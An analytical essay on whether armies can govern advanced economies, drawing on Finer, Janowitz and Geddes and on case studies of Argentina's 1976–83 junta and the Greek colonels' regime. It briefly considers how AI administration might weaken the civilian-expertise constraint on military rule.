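# Can armies run complex economies, and would AI administration change the answer?

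## Military rule and the claim that armies cannot run advanced economies

Military rule is government by officers of the armed forces. It usually begins with a coup, a sudden and unlawful seizure of government by state insiders, most often soldiers. It can last weeks or decades. Military rule was common in Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and much of Asia in the twentieth century, but has become less so since the 1990s, as Geddes, Frantz and Wright report in *Military Rule* (2014). It has been rare in the richest industrial countries since the Second World War.

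One of several explanations scholars have given for that last fact is that officers can seize a finance ministry quickly but mostly do not know how to forecast revenue, pay pensions or keep power stations supplied. If this is right, a more complex economy should make a military government perform worse and want to leave sooner, and should make military rule less attractive to officers who have not yet tried it. The best-known version of the argument comes from the British political scientist Samuel Finer, in *The Man on Horseback* (1962). It has new practical interest because AI systems can now do some of this office work. If officers could get the work done without the civilians who do it today, a supposed constraint on military government might weaken.

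### What counts as military rule

A junta is a group of senior officers who govern together after a coup. Even in an openly military government, they can make the decisions and leave others to run the ministries. In Sudan around 1961, one of Finer's cases, a Supreme Council of twelve officers held the real power and appointed a separate council of ministers, made up of seven of the officers and five civilians.

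Geddes and colleagues divide dictatorships led by officers into two types. In a military regime, the dictator has to consult other senior officers, who can constrain him. Their example is Brazil from 1964 to 1985, where the great majority of officers supported the coup and kept bargaining over each presidential succession. A military strongman rules without that constraint. Idi Amin of Uganda was also a soldier, but he had many fellow officers murdered and did not usually need to bargain with the rest. In their account, the clearest sign of a military regime is that the officer corps can hold the leader to a fixed term and manage the choice of a successor.

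Military regimes seldom begin under a strongman. Just after a coup, the leaders tend to share power, since any officer with a few hundred troops could remove a new leader. One officer gains the upper hand later by playing factions against each other, often with the help of a civilian party that makes him less dependent on the army.

Estimates of how common military rule has been depend heavily on how it is defined. Researchers measure it in country-years, meaning one country for one year. For 1946 to 2008, a widely used dataset by Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland contains 1,737 military country-years, because it includes every dictatorship whose leader is or was a member of the armed forces. The dataset by Geddes and colleagues contains 575, because it includes only governments in which other officers have real influence.

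Findings about military rulers depend on how a dataset defines military rule. Scholars who used the broad dataset concluded that military dictators were especially likely to end up dead, jailed or in exile after losing office. Scholars who used the narrow one concluded that this was true of one-man dictators instead. The two findings are compatible because men with a military past led a little over half of the one-man dictatorships, and the broad dataset classifies those men as military dictators.

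Testing whether a military career prepares anybody to run an economy means looking at every dictator in uniform, so the 1,737 country-years are the right data to use. The 575 country-years are a better guide to whether officers who govern badly decide to give up power, because that question concerns governments in which officers can make the decision together. A strongman may try to stay in power despite a ruined economy, since he has more reason than his colleagues to fear what comes afterwards. Finer, who wrote long before anybody had compiled such data, did not firmly separate juntas from strongmen, and his examples include both.

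### The work a government needs done

In a country with private firms, most economic decisions never go through a ministry, and the state has to supply a narrower but more varied set of things than "running the economy" suggests.

Civil servants carry out policy. They assess taxes, pay pensions, issue import licences and keep the records this work depends on. Technocrats are unelected civilian experts, usually economists, whose authority comes from their training. They design policy, deciding such things as how large a deficit the state can carry or whether to fix the exchange rate. Managers run state-owned enterprises such as railways and oil companies. A government's administrative capacity is the skilled staff, records and routines that let it design and carry out policy.

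An army's skills match this list unevenly. Officers spend their careers moving fuel, food and spare parts over long distances, which is close to what some managers do, but very few have ever had to think about interest rates. Deciding the aims of policy, such as whether to accept unemployment in order to bring prices down, is not the job of any of these professions. It falls to whoever holds power, which after a coup means the officers.

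### Finer's argument

Finer thought that the obedience of armies to governments needed explaining, whereas most people take it as natural and look for special reasons when an army rebels. Of the 46 states that had been independent for more than a century when he wrote, 26 had undergone some form of military intervention in politics since 1918, usually violent.

Finer argued that armies have three large advantages over any civilian body. The first is organization. A modern army has a central command, a strict hierarchy, discipline, its own communications and a strong sense of belonging. A church or a large firm may have some of these, but its members can leave, whereas a deserter faces heavy punishment. Armies also tend to have prestige, because people associate soldiers with courage and self-sacrifice. Finer noted that this prestige varies, since Egyptians despised the profession of arms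 before 1952 and the French changed their minds about it more than once in the nineteenth century. Finally, armies have nearly all the effective weapons.

He weighed these advantages against two weaknesses that he called crippling. One was the armed forces' "technical inability to administer any but the most primitive community". The other was their lack of legitimacy, the wide acceptance of a government's right to rule that leads most people to obey without being forced. Together, he argued, these weaknesses prevented soldiers from ruling openly and without civilian collaboration, except in unusual cases and for short periods.

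Finer thought an army's technical weakness was relative to the complexity of the economy it had to run, and did not think armies get worse at administration as a country develops. In a very simple economy, an army may well be the most capable organization, since it has its own supply system, engineers, signals and schools, and in that respect resembles a small state. His example was Laos, then a country of about one and a half million people who lived mostly by subsistence farming, with few communications apart from the Mekong river. A ruler of such a country has to provide only order and communications, and an army can provide both.

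As the division of labour advances, industry grows, followed by the service trades, and occupations multiply that require training officers do not receive. The society comes to need a professional bureaucracy, technicians and organized labour. An army's skills do not keep pace, because they depend on what it needs for fighting. At some point the army can no longer govern from its own resources and has to coax or coerce civilians into working with it. Finer concluded that an army is weakened to the extent that it depends on civilians.

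He left the mechanism of that last step largely implicit, but it is easy to infer. People who do work that their rulers cannot do can also work slowly, report misleadingly, resign, or ask for something in return. In a passage that Geddes and colleagues quote, the later scholars Clapham and Philip wrote that a stable military regime needs civilian allies who accept a subordinate place in exchange for a share in running the state and in the benefits it hands out.

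Legitimacy matters in Finer's account for two reasons. A government whose only claim to rule is its strength invites anyone stronger to replace it, and he pointed to Iraq, which had six coups between 1936 and 1941. Force is also an inefficient way to get things done. He asked the reader to imagine a village schoolmaster who has to drag every child from home, beat a few to frighten the others, and force them to sit down. He would have little time left to teach, while a schoolmaster whose authority the children accept could teach nearly all the time. *Pen, Sword, and People*, an article on officers who take power in new states, makes the same point about administration in general, arguing that issuing the right orders is not enough because the state's aims require active compliance, not just passive acceptance, from much of the population.

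In this argument, the two weaknesses combine in advanced societies, where officers most need civilian help. These societies also tend to have strong parties, unions and associations, and settled ideas about who may lawfully govern. The public there would regard a military government as a usurper, and civilians would withhold the help the army needs.

That argument describes only a tendency, as Finer knew. He observed that a people may reach a high level of material culture and still have little attachment to civilian institutions. Such a country would have a complex economy and a public fairly willing to accept military rule. Only the officers' technical weakness would stand in their way, so these countries offer the clearest test of whether that weakness is enough to stop them.

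Finer considered the military's lack of legitimacy a more serious weakness than its technical shortcomings. He called it the "cardinal" weakness, and when he summed up what had kept armies from ruling the whole world, he named the moral barrier and did not mention the technical one. The claim that military incompetence alone keeps officers out of government is therefore stronger than Finer's.

### His evidence: cabinets and occupied Germany

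Finer's first evidence was a count of ministers, which showed many civilians in governments that everybody described as military dictatorships. In March 1961 soldiers held 7 of the 16 cabinet posts in Iraq; at about the same time they held 3 of 14 in Pakistan and 6 of 18 in Spain. All-military cabinets existed but did not last. General Primo de Rivera governed Spain with one from 1923 and brought in a largely civilian cabinet in 1925. Argentina's officers took nearly every senior post in 1943, and civilians replaced them after 1944. Even when officers held the most posts, the finance minister was a civilian. In Peru in 1948 General Odría put colonels in charge of health, education, labour, justice and the treasury, and within two years half the cabinet was civilian.

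The pattern is real, but it supports the technical argument less than it appears to. A general might appoint a civilian minister because no colonel understands the budget, or because a civilian makes the government look more lawful. Finer himself remarked that military dictatorships usually put up a quasi-civilian façade as fast as they can. Counting ministers cannot distinguish between these motives. The theory also predicts that the share of civilian ministers will rise with economic complexity, but it does not do so in these countries. Pakistan was the poorest of the three and had the smallest share of soldiers in its cabinet, perhaps because it had inherited a trained civil service from British India. Three cases cannot settle the question, but they suggest that officers appoint civilians where good ones are available, as well as where the economy requires them.

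Finer's second piece of evidence was the Allied military government of Germany and Italy at the end of the Second World War. He chose it because it should have been an easy case. The populations were cooperative and wanted their economies restored, while many juntas face people who are sullen or openly hostile. Even so, the occupying armies could not do the job with soldiers alone. The American authorities in Germany filled their economic posts, including those of advisers and division heads, with men from American industry and finance. The army also had to recruit civilian specialists in law, finance, public health, transport and several other fields because it had so few of its own.

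With that help, the occupiers repaired physical things well, but they did much less well at removing Nazis from public life, reviving politics and re-educating the population. According to an account that Finer quotes, replacing a broken water main was much easier than picking a suitable mayor, because rulers and ruled agreed on what a good water main was but might not agree on what "suitable" meant. The professional soldiers, he concluded, saw their task as little more than keeping the country running, and eventually they only made policy and left their own civilian staffs and the local population to carry it out.

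This is good evidence that an army needs civilian experts to run an industrial country, but poor evidence that it will fail because it needs them. The American army found its experts easily because it could draw on a large economy at home whose businessmen wanted the occupation to succeed. A junta has to recruit from the people whose government it has just overthrown. The German case therefore suggests that the terms on which officers can hire experts matter more than whether the officers have the expertise themselves.

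### Janowitz on competing goals

The water main and the mayor suggest a different weakness, which the American sociologist Morris Janowitz described two years after Finer. His essay *The Military in the Political Development of New Nations* (1964) covers the recently independent states of Asia, the Middle East and Africa. The Spanish defence-studies centre CESEDEN published a translation, *Los militares en el desarrollo politico de las nuevas naciones*, in 1981.

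Janowitz thought fairly highly of what officers could do in a limited field. They trained technicians, though in modest numbers. The Pakistani army's apprentice school trained only about 250 a year in the 1950s. In Burma, an army institute that began by supplying the troops grew in 1961 into a corporation with interests in steel, medicines, cement and shipping. Sudanese officers steadied the production and sale of cotton. But the Indonesian army could not control corruption in the country's commodity trade, and it played a small and ineffective part in running the nationalized estates.

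He concluded from such cases that, as a rule of thumb, officers are less effective the wider the area of the economy they try to direct. They can manage a particular plant reasonably well. When they try to direct a whole sector, or the economy from the centre, they run short of people, because sustained work in even one sector can drain an army of its able staff. They also face problems for which they have neither the training nor suitable goals.

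Janowitz differs from Finer in mentioning goals. Geddes and colleagues summarize his point as the military's lack of experience in arbitrating among competing goals. A battalion commander normally receives an objective and has to find the means, but whoever runs an economy has to choose the objectives too. Cheap food pleases the cities and ruins farmers, and a wage rise may not be compatible with a stable currency, even if both are desirable. The government has to decide who loses and then deal with those people afterward.

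Janowitz describes officers as badly prepared for this by temperament as well as by training. In an earlier installment of the same CESEDEN essay, Janowitz (1980) wrote that officers in the new nations disliked the bargaining of party politics and distrusted compromise and indirect solutions. They tended to believe that any problem, including a social one, had a simple and direct answer that a capable leader could identify. He thought that officers in the industrial West had at least learned to respect what politicians do. He was not describing the armies of industrialized dictatorships, so it remains unclear how far the description fits them.

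A shortage of skill and an inability to choose between goals call for different remedies. Officers can hire an economist who knows how to stop inflation, but they cannot hire someone to choose between goals for them without handing over the decision. Pakistan in the early 1960s shows the difference. Civilian experts ran the central ministries and, by Janowitz's account, had considerable autonomy. Economic growth was still unremarkable, which he attributed partly to heavy spending on the armed forces. The experts could presumably see the economic effects of that spending, but they could not decide whether the army should get the money.

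Janowitz inferred that military governments would not raise growth rates. As Geddes and colleagues observe, this inference holds only if officers make the basic economic decisions themselves or interfere in them. It would not apply to officers who delegated economic policy to civilian experts and then left it alone. The same objection bears on Finer's argument. From the 1960s, officers who took power in several of the more industrialized countries of South America, including Brazil and Argentina, tried to delegate in this way by putting technocrats in charge of the economy. A few of these governments looked successful and durable enough to make scholars rethink their beliefs about military incompetence.

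### The competence deterrent as a chain of claims

Together, these arguments suggest that officers refrain from taking or keeping power because they expect to govern badly. This supposed effect can be called the competence deterrent. It depends on a chain of claims, each of which could be true even if the next is false.

1. Officers lack the skills that an advanced economy demands of its government.
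2. They cannot borrow those skills safely, because the civilians who have them will refuse, obstruct, or want a share of power in return.
3. Military governments of advanced economies therefore govern badly.
4. Because they govern badly, the officers give up government and return to the barracks, which means that the army leaves politics but goes on existing as an armed force.
5. Other officers foresee this and do not seize power.

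The claim that officers lack the necessary skills is the best supported of these claims but the least important, because most elected ministers could not draw up a budget unaided either. Ministers rely on people who can, so the more important question is whether officers can do the same.

The early evidence on armies borrowing civilian expertise is thin. Finer's evidence on cabinets shows that officers do use civilians, and occupied Germany shows that they must, but neither shows what officers give up by doing so. Reviewing half a century of later research, Geddes and colleagues report many cases in which officers worked with civilian administrators and technocrats, and they judge that officers were better at organizing civilian support than the early writers had expected. A closer look at particular governments is needed to tell whether officers could do this without giving up control or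 spoiling the experts' work by interfering.

Neither Finer nor Janowitz made the comparison needed to show that military regimes govern badly. Finer wrote that these regimes had shown "less than average capacity for statesmanship or economics", and he named several that had left disorder or ruin behind them, including those of Perón in Argentina and Kassim in Iraq. But officers often take over in the middle of an economic crisis. A fair test would compare military regimes with civilian governments that faced equally severe crises, and would measure how much of the difference came from a lack of skill.

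Officers may also stay in power despite governing badly. Finer himself concluded that soldiers who have intervened can "neither stay nor go", since they cannot make their rule legitimate and dare not let their enemies back in. Open military rule was usually short in his cases, but the same men often stayed on as nominally civilian rulers. General Odría of Peru resigned in 1950 to stand for president, and won unopposed after the authorities disqualified the only other candidate. When officers do withdraw, the economy may not be the cause. Geddes and colleagues emphasize another motive, the fear that political quarrels will split the army.

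The claim about foresight is the most doubtful of the five, because it concerns what officers believe, and a record of economic failure does not show that they took it as a warning. Finer insisted that officers are restrained by their acceptance of the principle that civilians ought to be in charge, which is a reason not to take power even if they would use it well. Janowitz's portrait of officers weakens the claim further. He describes men who think that every problem has a simple solution and that politicians are too weak to apply it, and the prospect of failure will not deter such men because they will not expect to fail.

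AI administration, meaning AI systems that do the work of civil servants, economic advisers and managers of state enterprises, would affect the step in this argument about borrowing skill. The officers would be no more skilled than before, but they would have a source of skilled labour that does not resign or belong to a union and, if it works as its owners intend, does not ask for a share of power. How much of the work such systems can do is a separate question. If they can do most of it, bad government would no longer result from a lack of skill, but it might still result from false information, quarrels among the officers over what the economy is for, investors who distrust the government's promises, or a public that will not cooperate.

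AI could weaken the claim about foresight in a different way, because that claim depends on what generals expect. A general who wrongly believes that AI systems will run the economy for him is no more deterred than one who is right.

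## Argentina, 1976 to 1983: trained economists under a divided junta

Argentina is a fairly direct test of whether military rulers can make up for the skills they lack by appointing people who have them. The officers who seized power in March 1976 put a civilian minister with a staff of economists in charge of the economy and kept him in the post for five years. By the time he left, dozens of banks had failed and savers were moving their money abroad. The generals' ignorance of economics cannot be the whole explanation, because they did not design the policy. The economists may have made the mistakes themselves, or the officers may have spoiled their work. The minister also blamed events abroad.

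### The inheritance and the minister

The commanders of the army, navy and air force formed a junta and made the army commander, General Jorge Videla, president. Their government kidnapped, tortured and killed thousands of people it regarded as subversives, and it took control of the unions. The government they overthrew belonged to the Peronist movement, which Juan Perón had built on organized labour and protected industry. The Peronist government had lost control of inflation. *From Martinez de Hoz to Alfonsin* (Dornbusch and de Pablo, 1990) puts the rise in consumer prices at nearly 40% a month in March 1976, a rate that would multiply prices more than fiftyfold in a year.

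The new economy minister, José Alfredo Martínez de Hoz, had headed the steel company Acindar and held high office under earlier governments. His ministry covered public finance, farming, industry, trade, energy and transport. According to *Esos seis meses funestos* (Zicari, 2025), a history based largely on the recollections of the minister and his colleagues, Martínez de Hoz told the commanders before the coup that the economy needed structural reform. He thought this would take at least five years and asked whether they would support it for that long.

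He began by ending price controls, devaluing the peso and freezing wages, which cut real wages more sharply than ever before. Monthly inflation was below 3% by June, but prices rose by 176% in 1977 and again in 1978.

### The financial reform and the tablita

The Peronists had held interest rates well below inflation, so savings lost value and the treasury borrowed cheaply from the banks. A reform in June 1977 let banks set their own rates. The treasury was supposed to cover its deficit by borrowing in the capital market instead of relying on the central bank to create money.

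As part of the reform, the central bank made banks keep a large share of their deposits as reserves, initially 45%. It did this to make sure that they went on holding the large amount of government debt they already had. A bank that can lend only 55 of every 100 pesos it takes in has to charge borrowers far more than it pays depositors. To narrow that gap, the central bank paid banks for their reserves out of a special account. The account's losses, which in effect moved some of the state's deficit to the central bank, averaged 1% of national output a year from 1977 to 1981 and reached 2.8% in 1978.

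Because credit at home was expensive, firms borrowed abroad. They sold the dollars to the central bank, which issued pesos in exchange, so part of the country's money now came from foreign debt.

By late 1978 the junta had told the minister to bring annual inflation below 100% before Videla's term ended in March 1981. In December he announced the tablita, or "little table", a published schedule of future devaluations. The price of a dollar in pesos would rise by 5.4% in January 1979 and by slightly less each month after that, down to 4% in August. The government also limited the growth of public wages, public prices and domestic credit to 4% a month.

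The schedule was based on the theory that goods traded between countries cost about the same everywhere when priced in one currency. If the peso fell more slowly, import prices would rise more slowly, and local firms that competed with imports would have to hold their prices down. Other firms would expect less inflation and raise their prices less. The government published the schedule in advance mainly to change those expectations.

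But housing, haircuts and most other services are not traded across borders, and their prices kept rising faster than the price of a dollar. This raised the real exchange rate, which is the price of domestic goods relative to foreign goods in the same currency. Economists call such a rise a real appreciation.

Suppose the peso price of a dollar rises by 4% a month, Argentine prices rise by 6% a month, and foreign prices do not change. At the start, a shirt and a dollar each cost 100 pesos, so a foreigner pays $1 for the shirt. After twelve months, the shirt costs 100 × 1.06¹² = 201 pesos and a dollar costs 100 × 1.04¹² = 160 pesos, so the foreigner pays 201 ÷ 160 = $1.26. A gap of two percentage points a month has made Argentine goods about 26% more expensive in dollars within a year.

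An exporter in that position loses customers and a manufacturer faces cheap imports, but a financier makes large profits as long as the schedule holds. Dornbusch and de Pablo calculate that anyone who borrowed in New York and lent in Buenos Aires in December 1979 earned more than 50% a year. Investors poured money in, but many had a strong reason to withdraw it before the first unscheduled devaluation.

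### What the programme left behind

The peso had already appreciated by 20% in real terms between the coup and December 1978. It appreciated by a further 33% in the first year of the tablita and by 17% in 1980. Those figures compare Argentine wholesale prices with prices abroad. A second measure, which compares the prices of domestic goods and imports, shows a rise of only about 14% over those two years, so the size of the problem depends on the index. Imports grew by nearly $4 billion in 1980, which leaves little doubt that there was a problem. Inflation fell, but it was still 101% that year.

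The banks failed first. In March 1980 the Banco de Intercambio Regional, the country's largest bank by deposits, collapsed. By Zicari's count, the authorities eventually took over more than 70 banks and finance companies. Thousands of savers lost their deposits. Dornbusch and de Pablo blame dishonest management for the failure of the major banks. By the time the banks failed, borrowers were also struggling with interest rates far above inflation.

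The central bank could keep its promise about the peso only while it had foreign currency to sell. It lost nearly $3 billion of these reserves in 1980 and another $3 billion in the first three months of 1981. From August 1980 to March 1981 the reserves fell by almost 60%.

Much of that money was capital flight, which happens when residents move their wealth abroad because they expect to lose it at home. Nobody can measure this directly, since people often hide the money they send abroad, so Dornbusch and de Pablo estimate it from the country's foreign debt. They take the increase in debt, add incoming foreign investment, and subtract what paid for a shortfall in trade and interest or went into official reserves. They count the remainder as money that went into private assets abroad. From 1978 to 1982 the debt rose by $26.8 billion, and they estimate that private assets abroad rose by $23.4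 billion.

On that estimate, about 87 cents of every dollar of new debt was matched by private holdings abroad. Firms and the state borrowed dollars, the central bank sold dollars at the official price, and savers bought them and sent them abroad. The country as a whole was not much poorer on paper, but its government could not use its citizens' accounts in New York to pay its creditors.

### Three services with a veto

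The junta had designed its government to stop any one officer from dominating it. The commanders thought earlier military presidents had gained too much independence, so the three services divided the state among themselves, as Canelo's *La política contra la economía* describes. The army took half the provincial governorships, and the navy and air force took a quarter each. Each service had two cabinet posts, and only the education and economy ministries went to civilians. The junta stood above the president and could dismiss him.

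Under this arrangement, the economy minister answered to the junta and to periodic assemblies of senior officers. A legislative commission drawn from the three services reviewed his work. Each service also posted a liaison officer to his ministry, and in practice these three officers could veto its decisions. Canelo concludes that the system slowed decisions, caused constant stalemate, and spread old rivalries between the services to every part of the state.

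The navy's opposition came from its commander, Admiral Emilio Massera, who wanted to be president and saw the army as his rival. In 1977 he began giving speeches that attacked the worship of money without naming the minister. After retiring in 1978 he attacked the programme openly, and in June 1980 he called on the armed forces to abandon it. He never offered a workable alternative. Juan Alemann, the treasury secretary, replied that the admiral had listed good intentions without saying how to carry them out.

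Officers who ran state firms had more practical reasons to resist. The armed forces owned a large industrial group, with interests in steel and chemicals, that sold most of its output to civilians. Many officers believed that national defence required a strong state-owned industry. In August 1976 Alemann wanted to sell many state companies outright. Less than two years later he accepted that the railways and the state oil and gas companies could not be sold, and asked only to contract out some of their services. In 1978 the state took over a private electricity company whose assets were worth more than everything it raised from privatizations from 1976 to 1981.

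The junta settled such disputes on political grounds, as it did over the 1978 football World Cup. Alemann complained that spending on stadiums, roads and television facilities, which one estimate puts at about $500 million, would be inflationary. The general in charge of the tournament answered that holding it was a political act, which nobody could judge from an economic point of view, and that the junta had decided. This was the kind of choice between goals that Janowitz described, and neither more economists nor AI systems could have settled it.

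General Roberto Viola, who succeeded Videla as army commander in 1978, was a quieter opponent. He expected the regime would one day need an understanding with the political parties and unions, and the programme was alienating both. His allies in the labour ministry were gentler with the unions than the economy minister wanted.

Videla and the interior minister defended Martínez de Hoz throughout, and most of the air force supported him. In 1976 the army's hardliners obtained a planning ministry to direct the economy, but he helped block its main law, and its head resigned at the end of 1977. He kept some hardliners on his side by obtaining the foreign loans that the armed services used to buy weapons, and he did not contest military spending.

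### A promise that outlasted the president

The tablita depended on credibility: savers, investors and firms had to believe the government would keep its promises. A saver could gain a few percent a month by holding pesos, but a single large devaluation would wipe out many months of gains. Even a modest chance of one was a reason to buy dollars. Each purchase drained the reserves a little and made devaluation more likely.

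Videla's term was due to end in March 1981. The services argued over the succession for months before choosing Viola on 3 October 1980. Zicari counts eight occasions on which one Argentine military president replaced another, and this was the only one that the officers had arranged by agreement. They had meant the rules to prevent disorder, but because the handover was scheduled, savers knew almost six months ahead that the minister was leaving and when they needed to move their money.

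Viola made matters worse by declining to say who his economy minister would be or whether he would continue the policy. Savers concluded that he would abandon it. Martínez de Hoz said that he urged Videla to stay for another year or two and that Videla refused. The officers also rejected proposals to bring the handover forward or to name the next minister early.

In late January the two sides tried to agree on a common policy. Viola would not meet the minister, Martínez de Hoz, so the central bank's president negotiated with Lorenzo Sigaut, Viola's economic adviser. They settled on an immediate devaluation of 10%, followed by a new schedule of 3% a month until August. According to Martínez de Hoz, Viola approved the plan but then left for the countryside, and his circle denied any part in it. Martínez de Hoz had a reputation to defend, but Dornbusch and de Pablo independently confirm that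 Viola would not commit himself and that the minister broke his published targets with the 10% devaluation in February.

The 10% devaluation showed that the government would break its word, but it was far too small to correct an overvaluation that had built up over several years. On 20 March the minister restricted purchases of dollars, bringing back a control he had once been proud of abolishing. Sigaut, now economy minister, devalued by another 30% on 2 April and abolished the tablita.

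The officers' ability to hold their president to a fixed term, the distinguishing feature of a military regime, made his long-term promises harder to believe. Videla's promises could outlast his term only if his colleagues let his successor keep them. A strongman with no fixed term might have been more convincing, although nobody could have stopped him from changing his mind.

### Whose mistakes?

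The economists were partly responsible for the failure. Dornbusch and de Pablo set out a simple model of what happens when a government slows the currency's depreciation while inflation still has momentum. Inflation falls gradually, and domestic goods keep getting more expensive relative to foreign ones for as long as inflation exceeds depreciation. The currency is most overvalued when the two rates meet. To correct this, inflation has to stay below the rate of depreciation for some time, which happens through a recession. If savers doubt that the government will tolerate the recession, reserves can run out before the correction is complete.

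This matters for the minister's defence in *Controversial Issues*, a page on a website devoted to his record. The page notes that by the last quarter of 1980 prices and the exchange rate were rising at nearly the same annual rate, about 39% and 37%, and concludes that the policy was about to succeed when Viola replaced the team. If the model is right, the currency was then at its most overvalued and the painful part was still to come.

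The officers also influenced the choice of policy. Canelo cites a suggestion by the economist Adolfo Canitrot that the team may have turned to the exchange rate because the officers would not accept a recession and high unemployment in order to lower inflation. If so, the tablita appealed to the officers because it seemed to avoid a recession, but it only postponed one. The economists would still have been at fault for telling the officers that they could lower inflation without a recession, even if the officers had pressed them to say so.

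The officers' vetoes did their clearest damage to the budget. Dornbusch and de Pablo note that deficits stayed large and did not help reduce inflation, which is roughly what one would expect when officers protected arms purchases, public works and state firms. But the vetoes were strongest over spending and ownership, where the services had something to lose. The economists largely had their way over banking and the exchange rate, and those were the parts of the programme that collapsed. Luis García Martínez, the minister's chief adviser, later said his own colleagues had made a terrible decision in speeding up tariff cuts when the strong peso was already exposing industry to imports.

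The economists also disagreed among themselves. Older free-market conservatives on the team lost ground in 1978 to younger men influenced by the University of Chicago, and several farm officials resigned. Officers who knew little economics had to choose between rival experts. García Martínez recalled Viola saying that Sigaut was the only economist he could understand. García Martínez added that Sigaut was also the only one who told Viola that the exchange rate could be corrected without more inflation. García Martínez was not neutral, but the difficulty he describes is real, because hiring experts does not enable a ruler to tell which of them is right.

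Outside shocks explain less than the minister claimed. *Controversial Issues* blames the rise in oil prices after the Iranian revolution of 1979, but also says that by 1980 Argentina was producing 90% of the oil it used. A general rise in foreign prices would, if anything, have made Argentine goods relatively cheaper. The near-war with Chile in December 1978 unsettled prices just as the tablita began, but the junta had helped cause that conflict. The jump in American interest rates from late 1979 was more serious, because it drew capital out of countries like Argentina and raised the cost of their debts. Even so, Dornbusch and de Pablo attribute the growth of the debt in these years to domestic experiments and capital flight, and say the worst pressure from abroad came later.

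The defence is partly fair about the debt. According to it, public foreign debt rose from $4 billion to $14.5 billion in the five years to the end of 1980, exports grew faster, and the loans paid for power stations, pipelines and ports. But total foreign debt at the end of 1980, including what private firms owed, was $27.2 billion, and the state later took over private liabilities. The claim about exports is also doubtful, because the page gives their growth as 320% in one place and 200% in another. If the lower figure is right, public debt grew faster than exports.

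The minister has a better case on timing. *Argentina* (Rossi 2026) gives capital flight as $4.7 billion in 1980, $7.8 billion in 1981 and $6.5 billion in 1982, so most of it came in 1981 and 1982, years when he was in office for three months at most. Reserves had also recovered from the banking crisis by August 1980, and began their long fall as the services quarrelled over the succession. I would not infer from this that he could have saved the programme, because the peso was badly overvalued before the junta chose Viola and some correction was coming. The change of president probably determined the timing of that correction and made it sharper.

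### The handover of 1983

The officers initially responded to bad economic results by changing policies and presidents rather than giving up power. President Viola split up the economy ministry and put his predecessor's critics in charge of the parts, among them the general who had run the military's factories. The crisis continued, and in December 1981 the junta, having lost confidence in a second economic policy within a year, replaced Viola with General Leopoldo Galtieri, the army commander.

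Opposition had been growing for some time. The main union federation held a general strike in 1979. In early 1981 business groups organized a protest stoppage, which would have been hard to imagine a few years before, and office workers in Buenos Aires threw paper from their windows to celebrate the minister's departure. That July the main parties joined together to demand elections. Economic failure fed this opposition and gave people who had been silent about the killings a safer subject for attacking the government. Yet on 30 March 1982 the police broke up a large union demonstration in the capital, and the junta had still set no date for leaving.

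Three days later Argentine forces invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory that Argentina claims as the Malvinas. The invasion may have been partly an attempt to distract the public from the economy. According to Canelo, it also grew out of a bargain between the services, in which the navy supported Galtieri in return for a campaign to recover the islands.

British forces retook the islands in June, and Galtieri fell within days. The army alone then chose General Reynaldo Bignone as president, and the navy and air force withdrew from the junta in protest. Bignone took office promising elections. The military government had made no such promise during more than two years of severe economic crisis, but it made one about two weeks after the defeat. This timing suggests that the war was the immediate cause of the handover. The war had discredited the officers at the one task for which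 they could blame nobody else, and it had broken the agreement among the services on which their government rested.

The sequence of events cannot show that defeat would have ended military rule without the economic collapse. A military government with stable prices and some business support might have dismissed Galtieri and stayed in power. According to the figures Rossi collects, by 1983 inflation was about 350%, the foreign debt had reached some $45 billion, or 70% of national output, and wage earners had lost around 30% of their income since 1975. No sizable organized group still had much to gain from keeping the officers in power.

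Public opposition had its greatest effect on the terms of the military's exit from power. The officers wanted protection from prosecution, and when no party would promise it, they granted themselves an amnesty in September 1983. Raúl Alfonsín campaigned against the amnesty and won the election in October. Congress annulled the amnesty soon after he took office in December, and in 1985 a civilian court sentenced Videla and Massera to life in prison.

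## Greece and Turkey: economic results and the reasons the officers left

Argentina's officers lost a war in the middle of an economic collapse, so we cannot tell from their case how much the economy contributed to their fall. The two causes are somewhat easier to separate in Greece and Turkey. Greek officers seized power in 1967, oversaw several years of fast growth, then a burst of inflation, and gave up government in July 1974 during a military crisis. Turkish officers intervened in 1960, 1971 and 1980, and withdrew each time without having lost a war. Both countries had growing industry and depended heavily on foreign trade, so their officers faced much of the work that Finer thought beyond an army, although neither country was as rich as France or West Germany, and Turkey in 1960 was still mostly rural.

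### What the colonels took over

On 21 April 1967, five weeks before an election, a group of middle-ranking officers seized power in Athens. Pittaki, who has studied business and taxation under the dictatorship, identifies them as four colonels and a brigadier. Their leader, Colonel Georgios Papadopoulos, became prime minister that December, after King Constantine's attempt to overthrow them failed. The regime imprisoned, banished or tortured thousands of people, mainly for their political views.

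Unlike the Argentine officers, the colonels did not inherit an economic crisis. In *Before and After the Political Transition of 1974*, the economist Alogoskoufis (2024) calls the growth of the 1950s and 1960s a true economic miracle, which governments of different parties had achieved with sound budgets and low inflation. Output grew by an average of 7.7% a year from 1961 to 1966. Growth slowed a little towards the end of that period, when four governments fell in two years and strikes and riots became almost daily. Greece was therefore an easier test than most, because at first the officers only had to avoid damaging an economy that already worked.

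The colonels took charge of economic policy themselves. Colonel Nikolaos Makarezos, one of the leading conspirators, became minister of coordination, whose ministry drew up development plans and supervised the other economic ministries. He also gained strong controls over lending, because the state dominated the largest banks and a Currency Committee of ministers and the central bank's governor decided which kinds of borrowers the banks could lend to and at what interest rate.

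Xenophon Zolotas, perhaps the best-known Greek economist of the time, resigned as governor of the central bank in protest at the coup. The regime lost a respected figure, but other economists and officials stayed in their posts or filled the vacant ones, and the work of running the economy continued.

### Growth and an American forecast

The colonels began by trying to reassure investors, whom the earlier turmoil and the coup had frightened. They promised that private enterprise was safe, repealed a tax on property sales, offered incentives for building factories, and wrote guarantees for foreign investors into the 1968 constitution. They also increased public investment, which had stagnated in 1967, by 29% the next year, and raised the minimum wage by 22%. They steered credit towards industry and farming and held back loans for trade and housing.

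*The Greek Economy Under the Junta* (1972), a confidential CIA memorandum, reported that the Greek economy grew 7.5% a year from 1967 to 1971, faster than any other in Western Europe, with inflation of only about 2%. Real wages rose 4% to 7% each year, and manufactured exports nearly quadrupled. The CIA analysts compared the colonels' conservative policies with those of Brazil's military regime. They expected growth of about 7% to continue for several years, and saw little reason for any government acceptable to the army to change policies that "obviously have been working well".

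In 1974, less than two years later, Greece entered its first recession since the civil war of the 1940s. Washington valued Greece as an ally, which may have made the analysts more hopeful. But their account of the years before 1972 is broadly consistent with what Alogoskoufis and others wrote later, and it contains little evidence that officers could not run a growing economy.

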